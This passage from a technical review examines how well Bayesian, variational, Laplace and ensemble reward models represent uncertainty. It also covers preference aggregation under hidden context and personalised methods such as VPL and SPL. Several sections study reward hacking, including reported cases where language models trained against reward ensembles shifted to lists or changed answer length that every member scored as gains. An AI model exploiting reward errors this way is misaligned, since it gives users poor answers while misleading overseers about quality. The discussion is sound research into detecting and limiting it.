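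In an appendix to an earlier workshop paper, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) mention that they tried AVRIL, a variational method, and found its uncertainty estimates "unreliable for the purposes of active learning". They give no figures, and the lead author is the same as on the QVIRL paper, so this remark adds little independent evidence. It also concerns only AVRIL, not variational inference in general.

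In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, QVIRL's queries clearly beat random ones. This held both with Reward-EIG and with ActiveVaR, a rule that picks starting states where the apprentice might be doing much worse than the expert. The experiment had no sampler as a reference, so it shows that QVIRL's uncertainty is useful but not that it is the right size.

### What MAVRL measured

MAVRL, Baur and colleagues' method for combining several kinds of feedback, builds directly on AVRIL and also uses a soft constraint to tie its Gaussians to a single Q-network. It computes the likelihood of comparisons and ratings from rewards drawn from q, as the ELBO requires, but uses the Q-network for demonstrations and emergency stops. AVRIL's problem with uncertainty therefore applies most directly to demonstrations and emergency stops.

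Baur and colleagues' two main measures of quality are the return of a policy trained on the learned reward and the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences in scale, constant shifts and potential shaping. With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL reached returns of 100, 100 and 95.3 on three grids, where 100 is roughly optimal. It took about 5 seconds per run, compared with about 155 for MCMC. Some of this success came from more data. With a fixed total number of feedback items, comparisons alone scored 70.0 and 74.5 on two of the grids, while all four kinds together scored 52.9 and 46.3.

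Other tests gave MAVRL a wrong model of human choice. In one case the demonstrations came from an almost random expert (β = 0.1), but MAVRL assumed a nearly perfect one (β = 10). Its return fell to between 38% and 77% of the original value, depending on the grid. When the wrong assumption was about any one of the other three kinds of feedback, the return stayed at 90% or more of the original value.

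None of these experiments tests the posterior's calibration. Baur and colleagues map the variances and show that demonstrations reduce uncertainty along the expert's path, while comparisons reduce it more widely. They do not report how often the posterior's intervals contain the true reward, and they leave active learning to future work.

Another reason to distrust the size of these variances is that MAVRL multiplies the KL term by a weight, which Baur and colleagues tuned between 0.001 and 2, mainly to get good returns. Ignoring the soft constraint, a weight of 0.1 gives the same result as counting each piece of feedback ten times. This may produce a good policy, but the variance then no longer reflects the uncertainty that the original data support.

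### The missing test with two peaks

No published experiment appears to have tested a variational method on a reward posterior built to have two separate peaks. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (2021) uses a variational mixture with one component per mode, but these are modes of the expert's behaviour, such as several ways to complete the same task, and all of them can score well under a single reward function. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) fits a mean-field Gaussian to reward weights, using comparisons between language-model outputs. Its model has a linear reward, a Gaussian prior and a Bradley-Terry likelihood with a fixed scale, so the posterior is log-concave and cannot have two separate peaks.

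The gridworld test can't provide the missing evidence. Its posteriors might have several peaks because the expert plans ahead, but Bajgar and colleagues did not look for them. They plotted the reward distributions of a few states, one state at a time, and otherwise reported averages.

Checking one state at a time can miss a serious error in the joint distribution. If an approximation gave each of the café visitor's two rewards its correct individual distribution but treated them as independent, every interval for a single reward would have the right coverage. But the approximation would still assign a probability of about a quarter to the visitor liking neither coffee nor pastries.

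Dropping one of the peaks would lower the coverage for those two rewards, but an average over many states could hide this. If it halved the coverage for two states out of 64, from 90% to 45%, the average would fall by 1.4 percentage points. That is about the size of the difference between QVIRL and ValueWalk, and intervals that were slightly too wide for the other states would cancel it out.

ValueWalk might also miss a mode, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can stay near one of two distant modes for a very long time. Bajgar and colleagues report no convergence check for the eight-by-eight grids. If ValueWalk and QVIRL had both settled on the same mode, the distance between their posteriors would not show that they had missed another.

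The café posterior has only two unknown rewards, so a direct test could calculate it exactly on a fine grid of values, without a sampler, and compare the probability of each peak with the one AVRIL, QVIRL or MAVRL gives.

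## Do the reward models behind language models hide rival hypotheses in the same way?

Language-model developers seldom use mean-field inference for their reward models, so most of these models can't have mode collapse in the strict sense. They usually keep even less of the posterior than a mean-field approximation does. A standard reward model is a single neural network in which a pretrained language model, the backbone, turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small final layer, the head, turns the embedding into a score. Training yields a single point estimate of the weights, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*.

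When several reward functions fit equally well, the one that training finds depends on the starting weights. In the writing assistant's data, shortness and plain words always occur together, so the user's choices determine only the sum of their two weights, which is 1.39. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount. A linear reward model that starts with both weights at zero ends at about 0.69 each, and predicts that the user is indifferent between a short, technical answer and a long, plain one. If it starts at 1 for shortness and 0 for plain words, it ends at about 1.19 and 0.19, and gives the short answer a 73% chance of being chosen. Neither model's scores show that the other model fits the data equally well.

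### Where uncertainty estimates come from

According to the survey in *RewardUQ*, the most common way to add uncertainty estimates is to train an ensemble of reward models with different random seeds and use the spread of their scores. To save computation, the members often share a backbone and differ only in their heads, or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. Other methods are dropout, which switches off random parts of one network, and the Laplace approximation. Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each score, but that variance describes noise in people's judgements, not a lack of evidence. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which studies how to use uncertain rewards in training, gives an ensemble and a Bayesian head as example sources of the uncertainty.

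An ensemble resembles a posterior over a short list of reward hypotheses. For models that score partial solutions to reasoning problems, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) treats each ensemble member as one hypothesis and replaces the intractable integral over all hypotheses with a weighted sum over the members. The sum leaves out any hypothesis that no member has learned.

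### Recent models that do use variational inference

A few reward models from 2026 use variational inference, though mostly for something other than a posterior over reward functions. In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) infer how much each objective, such as safety or helpfulness, matters for a given prompt, and a set of features for each response. Their approximation treats the objective weights as independent of the features, and the features as independent Gaussians. But a single network with fixed parameters turns these quantities into a reward. The distributions therefore describe uncertainty about how to judge responses to a particular prompt, which would remain even if the right reward function were known.

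Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, give the model N example choices alongside the pair of responses it has to judge. The model outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that a person prefers the first response. With a uniform prior and a weight of λ/N on the KL term, the loss is lowest when the two parameters of the Beta distribution add up to 2 + N/λ. Hong and colleagues prove this for a single recorded choice, and the same calculation gives the same total when people disagree about the pair. With λ = 1 and 16 examples, the total is 18, the same as after 16 direct observations of people judging this pair. Examples unrelated to the pair raise the total by the same amount. As with AVRIL, the width at the optimum doesn't depend on the content of the evidence.

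*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest match to the mean-field case. Its model describes each response by a set of nonnegative factors, multiplies each factor by a nonnegative global weight, and adds the results to get the reward. The backbone is still a point estimate, but the global weights have an approximate posterior, which the method fits by maximising an ELBO with an adjustable coefficient on the KL terms. In that posterior, the weights are independent and each has a Weibull distribution, which has only one peak.

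This model could drop a rival hypothesis in the way the earlier sections describe. Its Gamma priors favour sparse weights, and if their shape parameter is below one, most weights are likely to be close to zero and a few large. If two factors always coincided in the data, the exact posterior would then have two peaks, each with only one of the factors mattering, and the approximation could keep only one peak. However, the model requires nonnegative weights, which rules out mirror-image solutions like those in the competence example.

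Duan and colleagues' experiments measure accuracy and resistance to reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model to get high scores for poor responses. Using 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, their method predicted 74.2% of held-out choices correctly, against 68.8% for a standard reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. When they tested it on comparisons in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. This is an improvement, but ignoring length is correct on that test, so the result can't show whether the method would have kept the length hypothesis if the evidence had left it open.

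Developers face few technical obstacles to using mean-field inference more widely. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian methods for adapting language models, includes BLoB, which fits Gaussians to LoRA weights by maximising an ELBO. A LoRA adapter is a product of two matrices, and BLoB gives a distribution to only one of them. Fixing the other removes most of the harmless duplicate modes created by flipping signs or reordering units. Modes that represent different reward functions could remain, and BLoB could miss them.

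### Why the Laplace approximation describes one peak

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained model. The weights θ* at the end of training minimise a loss L, which is the negative log-posterior up to a constant if training includes a penalty that acts as the prior. Near θ*, the loss is approximately

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*. There is no linear term because the slope is zero at a minimum. Exponentiating −L gives a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹.

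The Laplace approximation uses only the curvature at one point, so a second peak elsewhere doesn't affect the result. In the café example with 100 visits, the exact posterior is split equally between the visitor coming for coffee and coming for pastries. At the coffee peak, the Laplace approximation gives the coffee reward a mean of 3.36 and a standard deviation of 0.49, and the pastry reward a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This implies a 99.9% probability that the visitor prefers coffee. Mean-field inference tends to settle on the peak with more probability, whereas the Laplace approximation describes whichever peak training reached.

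On a ridge, the Laplace approximation does better than mean-field inference because H⁻¹ includes the correlations between weights. It is exact for the Gaussian ridge in the earlier two-weight example. But H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries. One shortcut is to keep only the diagonal of H, which gives exactly the mean-field variances, with the same errors.

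Cercola and colleagues avoid this shortcut by freezing the backbone and computing the exact Hessian for the head alone, which has about 512 weights in their language-model experiment. With a linear head and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is again log-concave, so it has no second mode for the Laplace approximation to miss.

But rival hypotheses can disappear earlier, in the backbone. Suppose the backbone has learned a single feature that rises equally when an answer is short and when it is plain. A short, technical answer and a long, plain one then have nearly the same embedding. The head gives each about a 50% chance of being preferred, and the variance of the reward difference is close to zero because the head's input barely distinguishes the two answers. The mean-field approximation in the two-weight example also made the user look close to indifferent, but a better approximation would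 have fixed that, whereas here even the exact posterior over the head's weights would give the same result.

### What an ensemble can keep

An ensemble can represent several modes because its members can end up on different peaks. In the café example, a member whose starting point values coffee more than pastries normally ends at the coffee peak, and the others normally end at the pastry peak. A large ensemble with symmetrical starting points therefore splits evenly, which happens to match the posterior. In general, the split depends on how many starting points lead to each peak, not on how much posterior probability the peak holds. A small ensemble can also miss a peak by chance. If two peaks are equally easy to reach, all five members of an ensemble end up on the same one about 6% of the time.

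On a ridge, the spread of the ensemble also depends on the starting points. In the writing assistant example, training never changes the difference between the two weights, so that difference varies across the members as much at the end as it did at the start. This spread is correct if developers draw the starting weights from the prior. If all the members train on the same data, they end with the same sum of the weights, even though finite data leave some uncertainty about it. Training each member on its own random resample of the comparisons gives the sum roughly the right spread.

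For each method, the table shows the variance it gives in the two-weight example and its answer in the café example. The ensembles are large, and their members start from random draws from the prior.

| | Variance along (1, 1) | Variance along (1, −1) | Chance that the visitor prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.10 | 1.90 | 50% |
| One trained model | 0 | 0 | 0% or 100% |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 0.19 | 0.19 | near 0% or 100% |
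| Laplace, full Hessian | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.1% or 99.9% |
| Ensemble, same data | 0 | 1.90 | 50% |
| Ensemble, resampled data | 0.11 | 1.90 | 50% |

Dropout is closer to mean-field inference. It switches off each coordinate of the embedding independently, so its samples form a product distribution around one trained model. In a linear model with both weights at 0.69, a dropout rate of 10% gives a variance of about 0.05 in every direction, however many comparisons the model was trained on.

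The ensemble results in the table depend on members that start far apart. But members that share a pretrained backbone start from almost the same point, with the same features, and differ only in a new head or adapter and in the order of the training data. If the pretrained model represents two properties as one, every head on top of it fails to distinguish them.

### What *RewardUQ* measured

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of small neural heads on a shared backbone, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, a linear head with the Laplace approximation, and dropout. The dropout version uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It derives an implied reward from how training changes the language model's output probabilities.

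The training data were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons) and two other datasets (about 77,000 and 273,000). The backbones came from the Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from a version of Qwen 3 that its developers had already trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA ensemble and dropout needed more computation, so those tests used models with at most 4 billion parameters.

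The ranking score rises when a model makes confident correct predictions and falls when it makes confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses' rewards do not overlap. The linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. Methods with a fixed backbone did much better when that backbone had already learned to score responses, which fits the idea that a head can only use distinctions already present in its embedding. The gains from increasing model size shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in the larger models.

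All four methods seemed well calibrated on the benchmark RewardBench for two backbones, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was below 0.1, and the corresponding error for the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. The second figure is easier to achieve than it looks, because it counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds. Very wide bounds would score zero, and these bounds are wide by construction because they combine the highest plausible reward for one response with the lowest for the other.

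More importantly, this kind of test can't show whether rival hypotheses have survived. Suppose one version of the writing assistant's reward model rewards only shortness, a second only plain words, and a third both equally. On new comparisons of the familiar kind, between a short, plain answer and a long, technical one, all three give the short, plain answer an 80% chance, and the user does choose it 80% of the time. All three are perfectly calibrated on these comparisons. But when a short, technical answer is compared with a long, plain one, the first version gives the short answer an 80% chance, the second 20% and the third 50%.

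RewardBench differs from the training data, so it tests some unfamiliar comparisons. However, the calibration measure groups all the comparisons that received similar predictions. A model that confidently predicts 50% for a large group of comparisons passes if the labels favour each side half the time, even if the model is wrong about what people want in every case.

The labels can introduce errors too. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-4 annotated UltraFeedback. A reward model trained on those labels learns GPT-4's judgements, including any systematic mistakes, and its uncertainty estimate covers only how well it has learned those judgements.

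The Laplace method in *RewardUQ* also changes the posterior to save computation. The paper follows earlier work in leaving out the weight p(1 − p) that each comparison has in the exact Hessian, so a comparison with an 80:20 prediction counts about six times as much as it should. A separate scaling factor then widens or narrows the intervals. Their final width therefore depends on design choices as well as on the evidence.

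### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested how much the members of a reward model ensemble differ. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

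On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reward models diverged once they were used to select outputs or to train the language model that produced them. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, but they also scored each other's top choices too highly, so their shared pretraining hid a disagreement that the preference data could not settle.

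This affected results in the summarisation task, where the researchers used reward models to select the best of several outputs. They then used a larger reward model to compare the selections with outputs from the original language model. The selections won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble drawn from five runs. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

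Even an ensemble of reward models from five separate pretraining runs was not varied enough. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score well on helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. This happened with the full ensemble and with three of its five members individually. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and those trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. The members scored these changes as improvements, so their scores did not indicate uncertainty.

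Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty reasonably for close calls but underestimate it far from the training examples. Training a language model against the ensemble moves its outputs into those regions, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. No member had learned the hypothesis that people are indifferent to lists, so, unlike in mean-field collapse, there was no such hypothesis for an approximation to discard.

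### What disagreement can and cannot measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the mathematics of shared errors. They assume that all J members score on a common scale and that their errors average zero over the candidate responses, apart from a constant offset for each prompt. In the simplest case, every member's error has variance σ², the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, and the members share the same offset. Then

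variance of the average score's error = σ² [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ]

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for a response. The two quantities always add up to σ². With five members and independent errors, they are 0.20σ² and 0.80σ². With a correlation of 0.8, they are 0.84σ² and 0.16σ². So if members become more alike, disagreement falls while the error of their average rises, and a system that treats disagreement as uncertainty becomes more confident as it becomes less accurate.

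No analysis of the scores alone can correct this. If every member gives lists a bonus, people may really like lists that much, or every member may overrate them by the same amount. Both explanations produce the same scores for every response, and therefore the same disagreement between members. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any shared error that varies between responses. The competence example was ambiguous in the same way.

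They also bound the damage when a system picks the highest-scoring of K responses. Apart from the constant offset, the average score overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, assuming the average score's error has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v. With σ = 1, five members and 64 responses, the bound is 1.3 for independent errors and 2.6 for errors with a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, even infinitely many members would barely lower the bound.

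In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models had an effective ensemble size of only about 1.5, meaning that averaging them reduced error as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would. The true effective size could be larger, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and they show that independent noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. In another test, on school mathematics problems, five reward models selected correct answers more often than one did, by 2.8 percentage points on average.

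Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by studying the language model that results from training. They assume that the reward models are bounded and drawn independently from one distribution, such as repeated training runs, and that the language model reaches the exact optimum of the usual training objective. As the number of reward models n grows, the language model approaches the one that training on the distribution's average reward would produce, at a rate of 1/√n. This matches training on the true reward only if the reward models' errors average to zero. Repeated runs from one pretrained base can be independent and still fail this condition, because every run inherits the base's errors.

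The theorem's guarantee for ensembles can also be weaker than the 1/√n rate suggests, because the bound includes a constant that grows exponentially as the penalty for departing from the original language model shrinks. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the constant can reach about 5 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not run experiments on ensembles, so their paper does not show how quickly real ones converge.

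A better approximation or more starting points can recover a hypothesis that the posterior still contains. But a shared error from the backbone or the labels, like a wrong model of human choice, would remain even if the posterior were computed exactly. Detecting such an error takes evidence from outside the ensemble, and that evidence may be unreliable. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

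## What if the disagreement is between people?

Even an exact posterior can look far too certain when the people who supplied the data want different things. Suppose developers show 10,000 people the same two answers, A and B, and 60% would always choose A while 40% would always choose B. A Bradley-Terry model with one reward function for everybody has a single unknown here, the reward difference between A and B. With a weak prior, its posterior centres on 0.41, the natural logarithm of 6/4, and has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

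The estimate is precise, but nobody in the population has the preference it describes. A reward difference of 0.41 corresponds to picking A 60% of the time. People who pick A at least 99% of the time have a difference above 4.6, and people who pick B that often have one below −4.6. Everyone in the population has a reward difference more than 200 standard deviations from the posterior mean.

The error comes from assuming that everyone shares one reward function, not from the mean-field approximation. The posterior is log-concave and has one peak, so MCMC and mean-field inference would give almost the same answer. A million comparisons would shrink the standard deviation to about 0.002 without moving the mean.

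The 10,000 choices can't reveal that error, because a population in which everyone picks A 60% of the time would produce the same data. Asking 5,000 people twice would distinguish the two cases. All 5,000 would give the same answer both times if the population were divided, but only about 2,600 would if everyone's choices were independent 60:40 draws.

### One ranking for everyone

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The obvious example is who is choosing, but the date, the annotator's instructions and momentary mistakes also count.

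They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data learns rewards that rank the alternatives by Borda count, a score from voting theory. An alternative's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a reward that can take any value for each alternative, and a small penalty on large rewards.

The result follows from the condition that the rewards satisfy at the end of training. Write p(a, b) for the share of comparisons that a wins against b, and r(a) for the learned reward of a. Then for every alternative a,

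Σ_b p(a, b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) + c·r(a)

where c is a positive constant that comes from the penalty. (Both sums include a itself, which adds one half to each side.) The left side is proportional to the Borda count. The right side increases with r(a), so an alternative with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

This amounts to a majority vote when there are two answers, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The model therefore scores B above A, by about 0.3 points, although most people prefer A to B. If the developers had left C out of the data, A would have come first.

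If the 60% pretended to like C more than B, B's share would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Borda count also doesn't measure how much each person cares. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else. Including it is worth 1.2 points per user on average, but the model scores leaving it out 1.39 points higher, because 80% of the choices favour leaving it out.

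No other learning algorithm could reliably recover the average from these choices. If the information were worth 2 points to low-income users instead of 10, including it would leave users 0.4 points worse off on average, yet every user would make the same choices. People in this model never choose at random, so how often they make a choice doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm fails in some case of this kind, even with unlimited comparisons.

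The ranking provably matches average utility if the deviations from the average are independent across alternatives and all have the same well-behaved distribution. Independence is plausible for momentary mistakes but not for groups with stable values, because someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next.

### A distribution for every response

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, and training fits

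P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(v_A + v_B) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variance describes variation in hidden context, not epistemic uncertainty, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

One pair of answers can't determine this variance. The 60:40 split only requires the fraction in brackets to be about 0.25, so a gap of 0.25 with a total variance of 1 fits as well as a gap of 2.5 with a total variance of 100. Finding out which answers divide people most requires comparisons with other answers.

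Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and the other half record which was less harmful. They measured r², the share of the variance in scores explained by the responses rather than by hidden context. It was 0.89 for a model trained on helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected that the labels mixed two criteria.

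The figures are meaningful only relative to each other. A second version of the method, which spreads probability over a fixed list of scores, gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone. A low r² also doesn't show that people disagree, since one person whose answers change from day to day would lower it too.

The distributions can still be useful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. For the second version, the rate was 32% when responses were ranked by their usual scores and 13% when they were ranked by the 1st percentile of each distribution.

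### Losing track of who wants what

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) object that a separate distribution for each item loses the information about which people hold which preferences. Their example has two groups and three states. To put numbers on it, suppose the groups are equally large, states 1 and 2 are each worth one point to the first group and nothing to the second, and state 3 is worth one point to the second group and nothing to the first.

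Each state on its own has a 50% chance of giving one point and a 50% chance of giving none. But a route through states 1 and 2 gives one group two points and the other nothing, while a route through states 2 and 3 gives each group one point. You can't tell from the separate distributions that one route is fair and the other isn't. A mean-field approximation fails in the same way when it gets each coordinate's distribution right but loses the correlations between them.

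Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues regard this as a problem for tasks with several steps. They accept that separate distributions are enough for a language model giving a single response, where the risk depends only on that response's scores. That seems right for judging risk, but it is less convincing for serving a particular user, because the system then has to apply what it learned from the user's earlier choices to a new response.

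Their own method keeps a collection of complete reward functions or policies. To choose one, it shuffles the comparisons and goes through them in order, each time discarding the candidates that disagree with the current comparison, unless all the remaining ones do. In the 60:40 example, about 60% of shuffles begin with a vote for A, so about 60% of the chosen candidates favour A. However, the supporting theorem assumes data without noise, and the procedure would represent one indecisive person as two opposed groups.

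### Several reward functions from rankings

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, had already proposed learning several complete reward functions from unlabelled data. Their model assumes that each answer comes from one of M reward functions, with unknown proportions α1 to αM:

P(ranking) = Σ_m α_m P(ranking | R_m)

"Multimodal" here refers to several sets of values that are all present in the population, not to rival hypotheses about one person.

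As the 60:40 example shows, anonymous pairwise comparisons can fail to identify such a mixture. Myers and colleagues therefore ask people to rank K items at once. They model the rankings with Plackett-Luce, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which a person picks a favourite with probability proportional to exp(R), removes it, and picks again from what remains. A ranking of six items contains 15 pairwise choices, and we know the same person made them all even if nobody records who that was.

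Building on an earlier result by Zhao and colleagues, they show that unlimited rankings identify the mixture, apart from exceptional parameter values, if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down. Rankings of six items are enough for two reward functions, and rankings of eight items are enough for six functions. The condition is sufficient, so shorter rankings may sometimes work.

Even an identified mixture has a posterior with several peaks, because swapping the labels of two reward functions, along with their proportions, doesn't change the model's predictions. These peaks are as harmless as those produced by reordering a neural network's hidden units, since each one contains both groups' values.

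In simulations with two reward functions, the two-function model's error fell as it received more rankings, while a model with a single reward function did not improve. Next, 24 people ranked landings of a simulated spacecraft. For each ranking, the person was told to prefer either soft landings (with probability 0.6) or staying in the air (with probability 0.4), and the algorithm didn't know which. The algorithm needed about 35% fewer rankings to reach the same accuracy when it chose the most informative sets to rank than when the sets were random.

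The method has two practical drawbacks. Designers have to choose M in advance or try several values, and ranking six items takes longer than comparing two.

### A latent variable for each user

Newer methods usually keep pairwise comparisons and record which ones came from the same person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known example, variational preference learning (VPL). VPL describes each user by a list of numbers z, called a latent variable because nobody observes it directly.

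VPL has two trained parts. An encoder takes a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian distribution q over z. A decoder takes a prompt, a response and a value of z, and outputs a reward. Training maximises

E_q[ log P(choices | z) ] − λ KL( q(z | user's comparisons) || N(0, I) )

This is the ELBO with an adjustable weight λ on the KL term. The prior, N(0, I), is a standard Gaussian in every dimension. The encoder and decoder are point estimates, so q describes uncertainty about one user, given a fixed model of how users can differ.

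Although q has one peak, it can represent two opposite preferences. Suppose z is a single number and the decoder favours A when z is above −0.25 and B when it is below. The standard Gaussian prior then gives a new user a 60% chance of preferring A and a 40% chance of B. One answer from the user can move q to the correct side. VPL has an advantage over a Gaussian placed directly on the rewards because its decoder learns coordinates in which a Gaussian works.

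Poddar and colleagues first tried VPL on simulated robots. In one maze, users wanted different destinations. A policy trained on a single reward function went to the wrong place for all of them, while VPL inferred each user's destination from a few comparisons. Choosing the most informative comparisons halved the number VPL needed.

For language models, the researchers created artificial users from UltraFeedback's separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One user always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. With GPT-2 as the language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a single reward function. The researchers had removed the comparisons on which the two users agreed, so a single reward function was right about one user whenever it was wrong about the other and couldn't do much better than 50%. The result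 shows VPL can separate two artificial users, but it doesn't show how much personalisation helps when people agree about most things.

### When the latent variable carries no information

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, March 2026) reports that VPL often stops using z. During training, q drifted to the prior, with mean zero and variance one, for every user, so the decoder gave everyone the same rewards. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known in other encoder-decoder models.

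Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the decoder ignores z. First, people's choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training and the decoder learns not to use it. Second, the decoder also receives the full prompt and response, which may be enough to predict many choices without z.

The KL penalty alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Its weight in the main tests was at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, so even if describing a user took ten nats, the penalty would be only 0.0003. Raising the probability of the correct choice from 57% to 58% gains about 0.017. On one dataset, VPL collapsed with the smallest weight tested but not with one ten times larger, whereas an excessive penalty would cause the opposite. Training appears to get stuck at a solution that is poor even by VPL's own objective.

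The swap test checks whether the encoder's output depends on a user's choices. It swaps the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison to create an imaginary user with opposite preferences. A collapsed encoder gives both users the same mean and variance. In a run that had not collapsed, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same.

The proposed fix, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), builds this pattern into training by adding a penalty when the real and imaginary users' means are not opposite or their variances differ. A series of invertible transformations then turns the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution that can have several peaks. The shifts in these transformations depend on the parts of the encoder's output that change sign under a swap, and the scaling depends on the parts that stay the same. SPL also uses z to rescale and shift the decoder's representation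 of each response.

Kim and Kim compared the methods on two datasets with artificial users, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, which have two and four types of user. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and three KL weights. "Active" is the percentage of the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. Ranges cover the three weights:

| Dataset and model | Single reward: accuracy | VPL: accuracy | VPL: active | SPL: accuracy | SPL: active |
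|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2, 3B | 62.3% | 62.0–62.4% | 0–88% | 62.6–63.3% | 70–93% |
| UF-P-2, 8B | 62.6% | 62.5–62.7% | 0–91% | 63.4–63.7% | 90–97% |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1% | 56.9–57.0% | 0% | 61.5–61.6% | 77–82% |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1–57.3% | 0% | 61.9–62.5% | 86–96% |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed in every setting and predicted choices no better than a single reward function. SPL didn't collapse, and gained four to six percentage points. With two types, SPL gained only 0.4 to 1.1 points over VPL. A single reward function already scores about 62% on UF-P-2, so the two types must agree on many of the comparisons, which leaves less to gain from telling them apart. Poddar and colleagues' dataset of the same name excluded comparisons on which the types agree, so accuracies on the two datasets aren't comparable.

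The UF-P-2 results also show that active dimensions are weak evidence of personalisation. At one weight, about 90% of VPL's dimensions were active with either model, yet its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the single reward function's. The encoder was producing different values of z for different users without improving the predictions. Kim and Kim also ran a more direct check, which replaces z with random noise from the prior. If the predictions stay the same, the decoder isn't using z.

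The flexible distribution seems essential to the fix. In component tests with the 8B model on UF-P-4, every version without the transformations collapsed, including one with the swap penalty. Transformations without the split between shift and scale improved VPL by only 1.5 points. SPL also depends on enough comparisons from each user. When Kim and Kim cut the comparisons per user from as many as eight to between two and four, the 3B model's accuracy on UF-P-4 fell to 58.1%, about one point above the single reward function.

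### Results from other groups

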